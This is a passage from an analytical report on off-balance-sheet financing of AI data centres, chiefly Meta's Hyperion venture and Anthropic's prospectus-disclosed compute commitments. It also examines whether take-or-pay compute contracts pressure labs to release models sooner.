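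The rent suggests that the parties planned for Meta to stay longer than four years. Repaying $27.3 billion of bonds at 6.58 percent in equal annual payments over twenty years costs about $2.5 billion a year, roughly the same as Blue Owl's 80 percent share of Meta's annual rent. If Meta left after four years, the borrower would still owe about 89 percent of the principal, or $24 billion.

Under ASC 842, a tenant must consider its economic incentives when deciding whether it is reasonably certain to extend a lease. Critics can argue that by 2033, when the first leases end, Meta will have filled the buildings with expensive chips, and that leaving could trigger the guarantee. Meta can answer that nobody knows what sort of data centre it will need by then. The four-year term also roughly matches the working life of a generation of chips, so it has a business reason as well as an accounting one.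 According to Van Nieuwerburgh, older data-centre leases typically ran for ten to fifteen years and tenants generally counted the renewals too, so their balance sheets showed more of what they would pay.

Van Nieuwerburgh also writes that Meta committed to five successive four-year leases, but Meta's filing describes a single initial term with options to renew. The difference matters because a binding commitment to all five leases would put twenty years of rent on the balance sheet.

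### The guarantee

A tenant that guarantees the value of a leased asset adds to its liability only the amount it will probably owe under the guarantee. Meta says payments under its Hyperion guarantee are not probable, so it has recorded no liability for the guarantee.

Together, this rule and the renewal rule can keep both obligations off the balance sheet even when Meta will probably owe one of them. Suppose Meta has a 60 percent chance of renewing after four years. If it leaves, there is an even chance that the campus will be worth less than the guaranteed amount. Renewal is not reasonably certain at 60 percent, so Meta does not count the later rent. The chance of a guarantee payment, which would average $5 billion, is 20 percent, so Meta does not count that either. Yet there is an 80 percent chance that it will owe one or the other.

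Each rule has a high threshold, and Meta's accountants apply the two separately, so both halves of a likely cost can stay off the balance sheet. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum." He also says that one of the two obligations is certain to arise, which is a little too strong, because in the remaining 20 percent of cases Meta leaves, the campus is worth more than the guaranteed amount, and Meta owes nothing.

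Meta would have had to record a liability if it had guaranteed a building that it did not rent. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, a company records a standalone guarantee at its fair value, roughly what someone would charge to take on the obligation. In the example, the expected cost is 20 percent of $5 billion, or $1 billion, before adjusting for time and risk.

### What Ernst & Young flagged

Meta's accounting rests on its conclusion that it lacks "the power to direct the activities" with the greatest effect on the venture's results. Meta gives this conclusion in its 2025 annual report, filed in January 2026, in a passage quoted in *Hyperion irony* (2026), an article in the capital markets magazine IFR. Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), gave the accounts an unqualified opinion, meaning that in its view they followed the rules in all important respects.

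EY also listed the decision not to consolidate as a critical audit matter. Auditors must use that label for issues that are material to the accounts and involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement. EY said auditing Meta's decision was "especially challenging due to the significant judgment required" in identifying the activities that matter most and assessing whether Meta had power over them.

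The Wall Street Journal called EY's comment a red flag, and IFR's columnist described it as a sign of a "borderline call". McKenna disagrees, because auditors use the label for difficult work, and a question can be difficult without being close. The label isn't evidence in the company's favour either, since it isn't meant to judge whether the accounting is aggressive. McKenna's reading is closer to the audit standard. But EY's comment was informative because it was new that year and specific to one deal, while much of what auditors write under this label is boilerplate. EY also identified the judgement about power that keeps the venture off Meta's balance sheet.

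IFR's columnist argues that a company that copies Hyperion cannot be sure its own auditor will accept the result, because management makes the judgement and the auditor tests whether it is defensible. The columnist also wonders how much influence an important client has over its auditor, but offers no evidence that Meta influenced EY. Meta has announced the El Paso venture with BlackRock despite the uncertainty.

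### Does Meta still bear the risk?

The critics object mainly to the economics, whatever the rules allow. IFR's columnist asks how a project can be off the balance sheet when Meta reports a possible loss of almost $46 billion on it. Under ASC 810, a company that is exposed to an entity's losses but has no power over the entity does not have to consolidate it. That rule does not settle whether the balance sheet gives readers a fair idea of Meta's position.

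The guarantee exposes Meta to losses much like those of an owner with a mortgage, but Meta would get much less of any gain. In the earlier example, Meta owes $9 billion because a campus guaranteed at $24 billion would sell for only $15 billion. An owner with a $24 billion mortgage would be short by the same amount. If the campus would instead sell for $30 billion, the owner would gain $6 billion, while Meta, with a fifth of the venture, would gain about $1.2 billion.

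Meta's promise set off a bidding war among lenders for the debt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025).

Meta's defenders can point to real differences between Meta and an owner. Each property has its own lease, so Meta can leave part of the campus and keep the rest. The guarantee has a cap and conditions, and it ends after sixteen years. Bondholders could still be owed several billion dollars at that point, so the deal does transfer risk to them, though late.

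It is less clear that outside investors have taken on the risk of building the campus. In *Who Owes What and Whose Debt Is It?*, a broadly favourable account, the former Indian central banker Gurumurthy (2025) says they have. Van Nieuwerburgh, drawing on the rating agency's material and the bond documents, says Meta bears all the risk of delays and cost overruns. His sources are closer to the contracts, and his account fits Meta's role as developer.

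The best defence of keeping the debt off the balance sheet is that Meta's notes disclose the initial rent, the guarantee threshold, the maximum loss and the reason for not consolidating. But the notes don't give the schedule on which the threshold falls or the conditions that would trigger a payment, so readers cannot work out what leaving in 2033 would cost.

Even some critics do not count the guarantee as debt. In *Closing A New Accounting Loophole* (2026), the investment-research firm New Constructs calls such guarantees a way to hide major liabilities. Yet it leaves Meta's guarantee out of its calculation of the company's debt and attaches a warning to its rating of the shares instead. The firm accepts that such contingencies are fairly normal in leases, but says Meta's stands out because it is so large and data centres can change in value so quickly. This approach is reasonable, because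 adding the full $28 billion to Meta's debt would assume that the campus is worthless, while ignoring the guarantee would assume that Meta could never have to pay.

### Is this another Enron?

Enron used special-purpose entities to hide billions of dollars of debt and inflate its profits, and investors lost more than $74 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uh-Oh! Is Meta Platforms Following in Enron's Footsteps?* (2026). Congress responded by creating the regulator that now requires auditors to report critical audit matters. The VIE rules were also a response to Enron.

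Meta's Hyperion financing resembles Enron's vehicles in structure. In both cases, a separate entity holds assets and debt, and investors rely on support from the company behind it, which could come due at a bad time. Enron had promised some of its vehicles its own shares, which were losing value when the vehicles needed them. A slump in AI would lower Hyperion's resale value and could hurt Meta's finances at the same time.

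The differences between Meta's arrangement and Enron's are more important than the similarities. Enron's finance chief ran some of the partnerships that dealt with Enron, and Enron used them to report profits it had not earned. Blue Owl is an independent company whose funds have invested in Hyperion, and nobody has shown that Meta used the venture to invent income. Meta also names the arrangement in its accounts and publishes its maximum loss, which is less than two quarters of its profit at its early 2026 rate, whereas Enron hid obligations large enough to help destroy the company.

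Before 2003, a company could generally keep an SPV off its books only if an independent investor supplied at least 3 percent of the SPV's capital, a rule Enron broke in one notorious case. The owner's equity in Anthropic's chip vehicle is a little over 2 percent of its capital, so the vehicle would have failed this test. Under the current rules, equity that thin makes the vehicle a VIE, and accountants then have to decide who has power over it.

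Off-balance-sheet financing of AI is also often compared to the 2008 financial crisis. *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026), a Straits Times opinion article about Hyperion, argues that the boom repeats a mistake of that crisis by moving risks off balance sheets. Banks did have to rescue vehicles they had kept off their books. But many of those vehicles relied on loans of a few weeks or months, and failed when lenders refused to renew the loans. Hyperion's bonds run until 2049, so bondholders cannot withdraw their money in the same way.

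### Other rulebooks and the rating agencies

Most large economies outside the United States use international standards, known as IFRS, for listed companies. Under IFRS 16, the lease standard, Meta would still record nothing until 2029, and would still count only the extensions it was reasonably certain to use. IFRS 16 treats the guarantee slightly differently, because a tenant includes the amount it expects to pay without first having to decide that a payment is probable. In the earlier example, Meta would record about $1 billion if accountants read "expects" as an average over the possible outcomes, and nothing if they read it as the single most likely outcome.

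IFRS 10, the consolidation standard, has one test of control for all entities. A company controls an entity if it has power over the activities that matter, exposure to varying returns, and the ability to use that power to affect those returns. Meta's case is helped by an example in the standard of an entity that buys customers' unpaid bills, where the only activity that matters is managing the bills on which customers default. Control can therefore depend on a decision that arises only when something goes wrong, which is how Meta reasons about finding a new tenant. Hyperion would probably stay off the balance sheet under IFRS as well, though an auditor would face much the same difficult judgement about power.

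Rating agencies can adjust a company's reported debt, and they routinely add recorded lease liabilities to it. But according to Van Nieuwerburgh, S&P leaves both the later Hyperion leases and the guarantee out of its adjusted figure for Meta's debt. S&P nevertheless rated the bonds just one notch below Meta, largely because of Meta's support. The two decisions are compatible because the bond rating depends on whether Meta would pay if required to, while the debt figure depends on whether that is likely to happen.

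In February 2026, Moody's said hyperscalers' disclosures "may not show the full picture" of their liabilities, according to IFR. Moody's still excludes most of the commitments it has tallied from its own ratios.

### Will the rules change?

Ella Karafiat, a fellow in the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant, told an accounting conference in December 2025 that data-centre deals may raise questions about variable interest entities (VIEs) and tenants' involvement in construction, according to McKenna. A tenant that controls a building during construction may have to account for it as the owner.

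It is unclear whether the SEC approved Meta's accounting for Hyperion in advance. Companies can consult the agency's accountants confidentially. Gurumurthy says that Meta "allegedly" has the SEC's approval, but gives no source. In July 2026, the securities lawyer William Edick asked the SEC for its correspondence about the Hyperion accounting. He made a similar request about Alphabet's venture with Blackstone. Both requests were still pending when Law Street Media's *Hard Questions for SEC about Google, Meta* reported on them, and neither alleges wrongdoing.

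None of this is a proposal for a new rule. FASB's main changes to the power test date from 2009 and 2015. Van Nieuwerburgh recommends better disclosure of renewal options and guarantees, which would let investors make their own estimates without forcing companies to record either everything or nothing. Changing the recorded liability would be harder because the amount depends so much on the method. In the Hyperion illustrations, recording the guarantee at its expected cost would add about $1 billion to Meta's liabilities, while counting all the renewals would add about $27 billion, including rent for years in which Meta might have left.

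## Do these deals hide what an AI lab has committed to pay?

Whether these deals hide a lab's commitments depends on which ones the lab records as liabilities, which it discloses only in the notes to its accounts, and which outsiders cannot see. An obligation that accounting rules keep off a company's balance sheet may still appear in the notes, as Meta's leases and guarantee at Hyperion do.

Accountants call a lab's lease on an unfinished data centre a "lease not yet commenced". The rent appears only in a note to the lab's accounts until the landlord hands over the building, when the lab records a liability. The conditions under which the lab could end the lease may never appear in the accounts.

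Contracts to buy computing from a cloud company are even less visible on a lab's balance sheet. As Sean (2026) explains in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, a purchase commitment stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. A lab that promises a cloud company $10 billion over ten years receives the computing month by month and pays as it goes, so the full $10 billion never appears as a liability.

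Notes to the accounts are useful to outsiders only if the company publishes them, and American law generally doesn't require a private company to publish its accounts. Anthropic was private until November 2026. The best available test of how much these deals hide is to compare what outsiders knew before Anthropic filed with what they learned afterwards.

### Anthropic before it filed

Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's announcements and the filings of companies that did business with it. SpaceX disclosed its contract with Anthropic when it prepared to list its shares, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. In April 2026, Amazon valued its investment in Anthropic at about $74 billion, which Fortune (2026) compared with Anthropic's promise to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. TeraWulf and the other developers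 reported their borrowing, which allowed Epoch AI to trace nearly $50 billion of debt.

Epoch AI added up what landlords and chip owners had borrowed, which was bound to understate what Anthropic had promised to pay. Anthropic's rent has to cover interest and the owners' profit as well as the debt, and its contracts with cloud companies involve no financing vehicle.

In many of the filings, companies also wrote "a customer" where the matching announcements named Anthropic, Cape Fear Advisors found in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. Google could report both Anthropic's orders and its own stake in the lab within larger totals. An American company must report when one customer supplies a tenth or more of its revenue, but it does not have to name the customer.

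In June, Augment tried to reconstruct Anthropic's obligations from this record in *Anthropic's S-1*. It described the chip vehicle's tranches fairly accurately before the deal closed, because reporters had seen the offer to lenders. But it could not tell whether Anthropic would treat its obligations as leases, purchases or contingencies, so it could not predict the balance sheet. By September, the news site The Information had counted $517 billion of Anthropic compute deals, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared with $750 billion for OpenAI.

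### What the prospectus added

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public, became public on 26 October. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, an analysis by Global Data Center Hub (2026), gives the main figures for compute.

| Anthropic's commitments | End of 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
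|---|---|---|
| Fixed or minimum purchases | $54.6 billion | $265.6 billion |
| Leases not yet commenced | $50.2 billion | $321.4 billion |

Over the same six months, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment. The leases it had signed were worth more than 600 times as much. Investors often use capital expenditure to judge how fast a technology company is expanding, and by that measure Anthropic was building very little.

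The two rows add up to $587 billion, but some obligations appear in both, so the true total for June was lower. The Information's figure of $517 billion may have been close to it. New and amended agreements after June added about $245 billion of minimum payments, and by November the total was around $900 billion. Outsiders therefore had a reasonable idea of Anthropic's commitments in the summer, but it was out of date by the autumn.

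They knew much less about the terms. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its prospectus, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an arrangement that lets the lab pay chip rent with notes instead of cash. The notes bear 9 percent interest, which is added to the amount owed. If Anthropic issued all $42 billion of them at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Rijo also found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Both terms affect how much pressure the lab is under, but the total it has committed to pay does not show them.

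Anthropic's balance sheet alone would have been a poor guide to what it had committed to pay. On 30 September, it showed a liability of $130.5 billion for notes that Amazon holds and can convert into shares, so Anthropic may never have to repay them in cash. It did not include most of the hundreds of billions of dollars that Anthropic expects to pay suppliers and landlords.

Even the recorded figure was open to dispute. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Adding it Up* that Amazon valued the same notes at $146.2 billion on the same day. Some difference is normal, because the issuer's valuation reflects its own credit and the two companies use different methods, but nobody has explained a gap of $15.7 billion.

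Off-balance-sheet vehicles probably concealed only a minority of what Anthropic has committed to pay. Anthropic has promised at least $276.2 billion to three cloud companies, with $121.3 billion going to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). These are ordinary purchase contracts. Under its newer approach, Anthropic Direct, the lab leases chips itself and houses them in facilities that other companies run for it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent on the five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest, about a seventh of the eventual total. Outsiders could not see Anthropic's commitments mainly because it was a private company. Those commitments would have been nearly as hard to follow if it had borrowed the money and bought the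 chips itself.

### Why the totals disagreed

Anthropic's first prospectus left blank the total it had committed to pay. Journalists made their own estimates, and Fortune alone published several the same day. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported at least $475 billion, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Forlini estimated $542 billion to $567 billion. In November, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed contracts, put Anthropic's share at $671.5 billion.

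| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing from the main suppliers |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of signed deals, plus an estimate for 2028 to 2031 |
| $671.5 billion | AIStockWire | Signed contracts at face value, including maximum amounts |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing plus chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, 2 November | Purchases and leases, including those signed after 30 September |
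| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, 10 November | The same, updated |

Some of these figures combine different kinds of commitment. Kahn's total includes $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which exactly equals the minimum Anthropic must pay the first three plus the maximum it could pay SpaceX, $120.5 billion. Inter Capital reported that either side could end the original SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice, so the SpaceX part is much less firm than the rest.

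Forlini's range includes an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for chips between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic left out of its own table of commitments. Forlini also writes that Anthropic signed the other $417 billion on 31 December 2025. That date must be wrong, because Anthropic's purchases and unstarted leases came to no more than $105 billion at the end of 2025.

Adding up the categories in the prospectus doesn't give a reliable total. The $265.6 billion of purchases, $321.4 billion of leases and $245 billion of later agreements come to $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the measures overlap. Amended contracts make double counting easy. Anthropic raised its minimum commitment to Google from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion within a week of its first filing, so a reader who listed the old and new contracts separately would have counted $114.5 billion twice.

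Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion in an amendment on 2 November, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) covers. Eight days later, Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion.

### When the money is due

Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments is due over many years. The lab owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Dividing each amount by the length of its period gives a rough annual bill.

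| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

If payments were spread evenly within each period, the whole amount would have a present value of about $630 billion at 6 percent interest. That is probably too low, because payments after 2030 are likely to be larger in the earlier years, while the five-year chip leases are still running.

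Not every commitment in totals like this may become cash spending. A lab pays only as suppliers deliver capacity, as Sean notes, and data centres often open late. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in the earlier amendment came from agreements that someone could still terminate or that depended on conditions such as permits, sites and suppliers' own financing. Anthropic can end even its firmest contracts, the minimum-spending agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, according to AIStockWire.

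The reply is much weaker for the next year than for the next decade. Agreements with conditions or termination rights accounted for only about $4.3 billion, or 6 percent, of the amount due within twelve months, compared with 24 percent of the total. The three big cloud contracts are also take-or-pay, so Anthropic would have to pay for the capacity even if demand for its models fell and the capacity went unused.

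Some future spending is also missing from the total. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements that do not fix an amount. Under some of its twenty-year power and data-centre arrangements, it must pay the cost of fuel, with no upper limit, and it has guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-centre company's power contract. It also buys computing at short notice, which cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its long contracts.

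Anthropic has committed to pay about $682 billion if we count only the firm part of the $895.4 billion. The figure rises to about $1.07 trillion if we count the full total and add the largest estimate for the agreements without fixed amounts. Both figures are defensible, which is a good reason to distrust any single number.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has not published anything comparable. It filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), which lets the SEC's staff review a draft prospectus before the public sees it. By August, the company was looking at a listing in 2027, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so the notes to its financial statements may stay private for some time.

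The compute figures OpenAI has given investors are spending plans. It told them about $600 billion in February 2026 and raised the figure to $856 billion in a July presentation, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI could cut a spending plan on its own, but it would need a supplier's agreement or an exit clause to cut a contract.

AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of signed contracts, based on details from OpenAI's suppliers. Oracle has about $300 billion of that, all from the Stargate project, and Microsoft has $250 billion. Amazon's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic total $248 billion. If Anthropic's share is the $110 billion minimum in its prospectus, OpenAI's is about $138 billion.

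OpenAI's total of $730.4 billion is similar to Anthropic's, but outsiders know far less about how firm it is. AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. It found no published cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts. OpenAI might have to pay nearly all of its total or might be able to cancel much of it, and the public evidence doesn't favour either possibility.

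A supplier can say a contract is fully funded without showing that the AI lab will be able to pay for it. In November, Oracle raised $20 billion and declared its OpenAI contract fully funded, dismissing any future reports to the contrary as "incorrect and wrong" (Dina 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). This seems to mean only that Oracle has the money to build what it promised.

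On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the $70 billion that had been circulating a few weeks earlier. CoreWeave's shares fell 8 percent that day and Oracle's fell 6 percent. Cape Fear Advisors' newsletter piece *Adding It Up* (2026) searched the filings that seven affected companies made on that day and the next, and found no mention of OpenAI. The timing doesn't prove that the news caused the falls, but they are consistent with investors knowing that suppliers depend on OpenAI and being unable to measure how much.

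The disclosure rules contribute to this because their numerical thresholds apply to one year or one transaction at a time. A supplier can sign a huge contract that brings in no revenue until 2028, and the customer will not count as a large one in 2026. Among the companies Cape Fear Advisors examined, the most extreme was Nscale, a cloud company with commitments of 3,133 times its annual revenue.

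### The hyperscalers disclose more, but analysts still struggle

Hyperscalers publish accounts every quarter, so they are a test of how much disclosure achieves on its own. In September 2026, Moody's put five hyperscalers' commitments, including leases, purchases and guarantees, at $2.8 trillion, up from $350 billion in 2023. Leases that have not started, which Sean counted at about $1.3 trillion, are the easiest part to follow.

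Purchases are harder to compare because Alphabet, Meta and Amazon count them differently, as Sean found in their accounts for September. A guarantee such as Meta's at Hyperion is even harder to add to a total, because Meta may never have to pay it.

Standard & Poor's warned in October that its analysis might miss some obligations. Rating agencies can ask companies for information that ordinary investors never receive, so this warning is stronger evidence of a problem than an outside critic's complaint. It does not mean that S&P had found a particular hidden debt.

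The hyperscalers' total should not be added to the labs', because both can include payments for the same data centre. If Oracle leases a building to serve OpenAI, Oracle owes rent that is in Moody's $2.8 trillion, and OpenAI owes Oracle payments that are in AIStockWire's $730.4 billion.

### What stays private

Anthropic's prospectus did not fully disclose its dealings. Cape Fear Advisors compared it with 2026 filings by the lab's suppliers, investors and landlords and found eighteen relationships. Both sides named each other in four of them, which were with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Only Anthropic named the other party in eight, only the other party named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two.

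Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, but its prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. The deal averages about $1.66 billion a year, or 39 percent of Akamai's annual revenue, so Akamai had to report it. For Anthropic, the full $11.6 billion is little more than 1 percent of its commitments. By contrast, Alphabet's contract with Anthropic brings in about 4 percent of Alphabet's annual revenue, and Alphabet refers to the lab only as "a private company." A reader who wants a full account of these deals has to read the filings of both the lab and its suppliers.

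Amazon and Google are also missing from the prospectus sections on Anthropic's close relationships with major shareholders, because those sections cover holders of voting shares and the two companies own non-voting shares. Nothing suggests that Anthropic broke a rule. The information is elsewhere in the document, but an investor who relied on the usual sections would miss two of the lab's most important backers.

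The loan agreements behind the vehicles are harder to obtain. Lenders to AI XPV Platform release their money in stages, and the agreement presumably sets conditions for each release. If Anthropic's finances weaken, it may also let lenders demand early repayment or restrict what the vehicle does. Lenders in a private placement rarely publish such terms, and there is no public list of all holders of the June notes.

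Loan terms like these can affect a lab's behaviour long before it misses a payment. Google can link funding to Anthropic's revenue, which the public knows only because Anthropic had to attach its contracts to the prospectus. A vehicle that borrows from private lenders doesn't have to publish its contracts, so a similar condition in its loan agreement could remain secret.

### What the commitments reveal about a lab's plans

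A lab's commitments give people concerned about AI safety advance notice of how much compute it will have, and compute is one of the main inputs to more capable models. Anthropic typically arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub. The leases in Anthropic's June total start between 2026 and 2028, so outsiders can expect a large increase in its capacity in those years, even though it has not announced the models it will train.

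The notice is imprecise because a sum of money does not show how much computing is for training new models and how much is for customers, prices differ greatly between suppliers, and construction delays can move the date by months. Still, Anthropic's $482 million of capital expenditure alone would have given no warning.

The figures also give a rough idea of how much Anthropic's revenue would need to grow to cover its contracts. Its third-quarter sales were $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due over the following twelve months. In the first half of 2026, it spent 55 percent of its revenue on compute and infrastructure. To keep that share while paying an average of $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030, it would need annual revenue of about $213 billion, roughly three times its third-quarter rate. It would need less if it accepted a higher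 share, and more if it bought additional computing.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it could still pay if demand fell short. If Anthropic still follows that policy, $213 billion is closer to a cautious forecast than a hopeful one. But the commitments were then about an eighth of their present size, and Anthropic has since told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet them.

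Anthropic's customers have committed to pay far less than Anthropic has. At the end of June, they were contractually bound to buy only about $10.8 billion of services that it had yet to deliver, and many could reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Whether that gap leads Anthropic to release models sooner cannot be determined from its accounts.

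## Do the payments push labs to release models faster?

Anthropic owes most of its suppliers the same amount whether demand rises or falls, while many of its customers can leave at short notice. Critics argue that this makes caution expensive, because a lab with fixed bills has to keep its revenue growing to pay them, and it does so largely by releasing better models. If it holds a model back for more testing, or takes one off sale, it loses income while its bills stay the same.

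Anthropic accepts the first half of this argument. It has warned investors that it has to grow quickly to meet its commitments, and, as Kahn points out, it also expects its growth rate to decline. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay from June 2026, states the second half most forcefully. It argues that a pause could bring Anthropic into conflict with cloud companies that are also among its largest investors, and that their contracts "are written around the brake never being pulled."

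### What a delay would cost

Suppose a lab's revenue is $5 billion a month, a little less than Anthropic's average in the third quarter of 2026. If it releases a new model on schedule, its revenue grows by 10 percent a month. If it delays the model by three months, its revenue grows by only 2 percent a month during the delay. In the worst case, it has to withdraw every model it already sells. The table gives its revenue in billions of dollars.

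| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total | Revenue forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release on schedule | 5.50 | 6.05 | 6.66 | 18.2 | – |
| Delay the new model | 5.10 | 5.20 | 5.31 | 15.6 | 2.6 |
| Withdraw everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18.2 |

Withdrawing everything costs seven times as much as the delay. Anthropic's compute payments over the year to September 2027 average about $17.7 billion a quarter. If the lab in the example had the same bill, it could barely cover it by releasing on schedule, with almost nothing left for salaries. The delay would leave the lab $2.1 billion short, and the withdrawal would leave it short by the full amount.

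The growth rates are hypothetical, although 10 percent a month is not unusually high. Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, or about 14 percent a month. The calculation also covers only three months. If the delayed model restores 10 percent growth but revenue never catches up to where it would have been, the lab forgoes another $4.9 billion in the following quarter. If customers were only waiting for the new model, the lab recovers some of the loss.

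A lab with no fixed payments would lose the same revenue but could cut its costs. Suppose compute takes 55 percent of revenue, as it did at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. If a lab rented all its compute by the hour and its bill shrank in line with sales, it would lose only the other 45 percent of the revenue, which is $8.2 billion for the withdrawal and $1.2 billion for the delay. A lab with take-or-pay contracts would lose the full $18.2 billion for the withdrawal and $2.6 billion for the delay. On these assumptions, fixed payments roughly double the loss in both cases. The true effect is probably smaller, because labs use much of their compute for research, and that part of the bill would not fall automatically when sales did.

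The same figures give a lab a reason to be careful. A three-month delay pays for itself if the extra testing lowers the chance of a complete three-month withdrawal by more than about 14 percentage points. But a real withdrawal would probably be smaller. If a government ordered a lab to take only its newest models off sale for 19 days, and those models brought in a fifth of its revenue, the lab would lose about $0.6 billion. On revenue grounds alone, avoiding that loss would not justify a delay costing $2.6 billion.

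### What economists predict about firms in debt

Economists have studied two ways in which debt distorts a company's choices. In *Theory of the Firm*, Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976) argued that owners of an indebted company may take gambles that are bad for the company as a whole. Suppose a firm owes lenders 100 and can choose between two projects. One brings in 110 for certain, which leaves the owners 10. The other is equally likely to bring in 180 or 20, an average of 100. The owners prefer the second project because they keep 80 if it succeeds and get nothing if it fails, an average of 40. If it fails, the lenders lose 80.

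Stewart Myers's *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977) describes the opposite mistake, in which owners refuse a good investment. Suppose a firm owes 100 and its assets are worth 80. Its owners could spend 10 of their own money on a repair that would add 15 to the value of the assets. The firm would still owe more than its assets were worth, so the lenders would collect all 15 and the owners would not pay for the repair.

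Like loans, leases and purchase contracts are fixed claims, and they can have similar effects. Releasing a model before the tests are finished looks like Jensen and Meckling's gamble, because the owners keep most of the gain from being early and others bear much of the harm if the model causes a disaster. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Long-term safety research is closer to Myers' repair, because the lab pays for it now and most of the benefit goes to other people.

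The comparison with Myers is weaker than it looks, however. The owners in his model refuse to pay for an investment because the benefit would go to lenders. Most of the benefit of safety research would go to the public, so even a lab with no debt would have a reason to spend too little on it.

Both distortions are also strongest when owners have little left to lose. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so its owners would lose a lot if a reckless release destroyed the company. On this theory, the pressure should be modest while the lab is worth far more than it owes, and grow quickly if its value falls towards what it owes.

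### The June withdrawal

No public evidence links the release of any model, or a decision to shorten its testing, to a particular debt or compute payment. The closest thing to an experiment came in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market days after the lab's $34.5 billion chip financing.

Anthropic filed its draft prospectus confidentially on 1 June. Broadcom arranged the chip financing on 8 June, and Anthropic released Fable 5 the next day. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* described the moment as "carefully calibrated for maximum commercial impact." That is consistent with commercial pressure, but the share listing and the chip leases came so close together that we cannot tell from the release date which of them mattered, if either did. Anthropic's own account gives no sign of hurried testing. In its *Statement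 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours with its own staff trying to break the model's safeguards before launch.

On 12 June, the order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own non-citizen employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone but kept selling its others, including Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls by 1 July without ever explaining them.

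Anthropic has not published an estimate of the revenue it lost. Its revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter, so all its products together brought in roughly $2.3 billion over the last 18 days of June. The loss must have been a small part of that, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, customers could go back to Opus 4.8, and subscribers were getting Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June.

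The withdrawal barely shows in the accounts. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter, and it made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter, when the models were back on sale, growth slowed to 47 percent and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss to expensive short-term compute and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The published figures cannot rule out that some customers moved to a rival in June and stayed there, which would have slowed growth later.

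The prospectus statement that Anthropic "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" refers to events in February, not the June order. In February, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. On the June order, Anthropic warned only that the government could do something similar again and that such measures could harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

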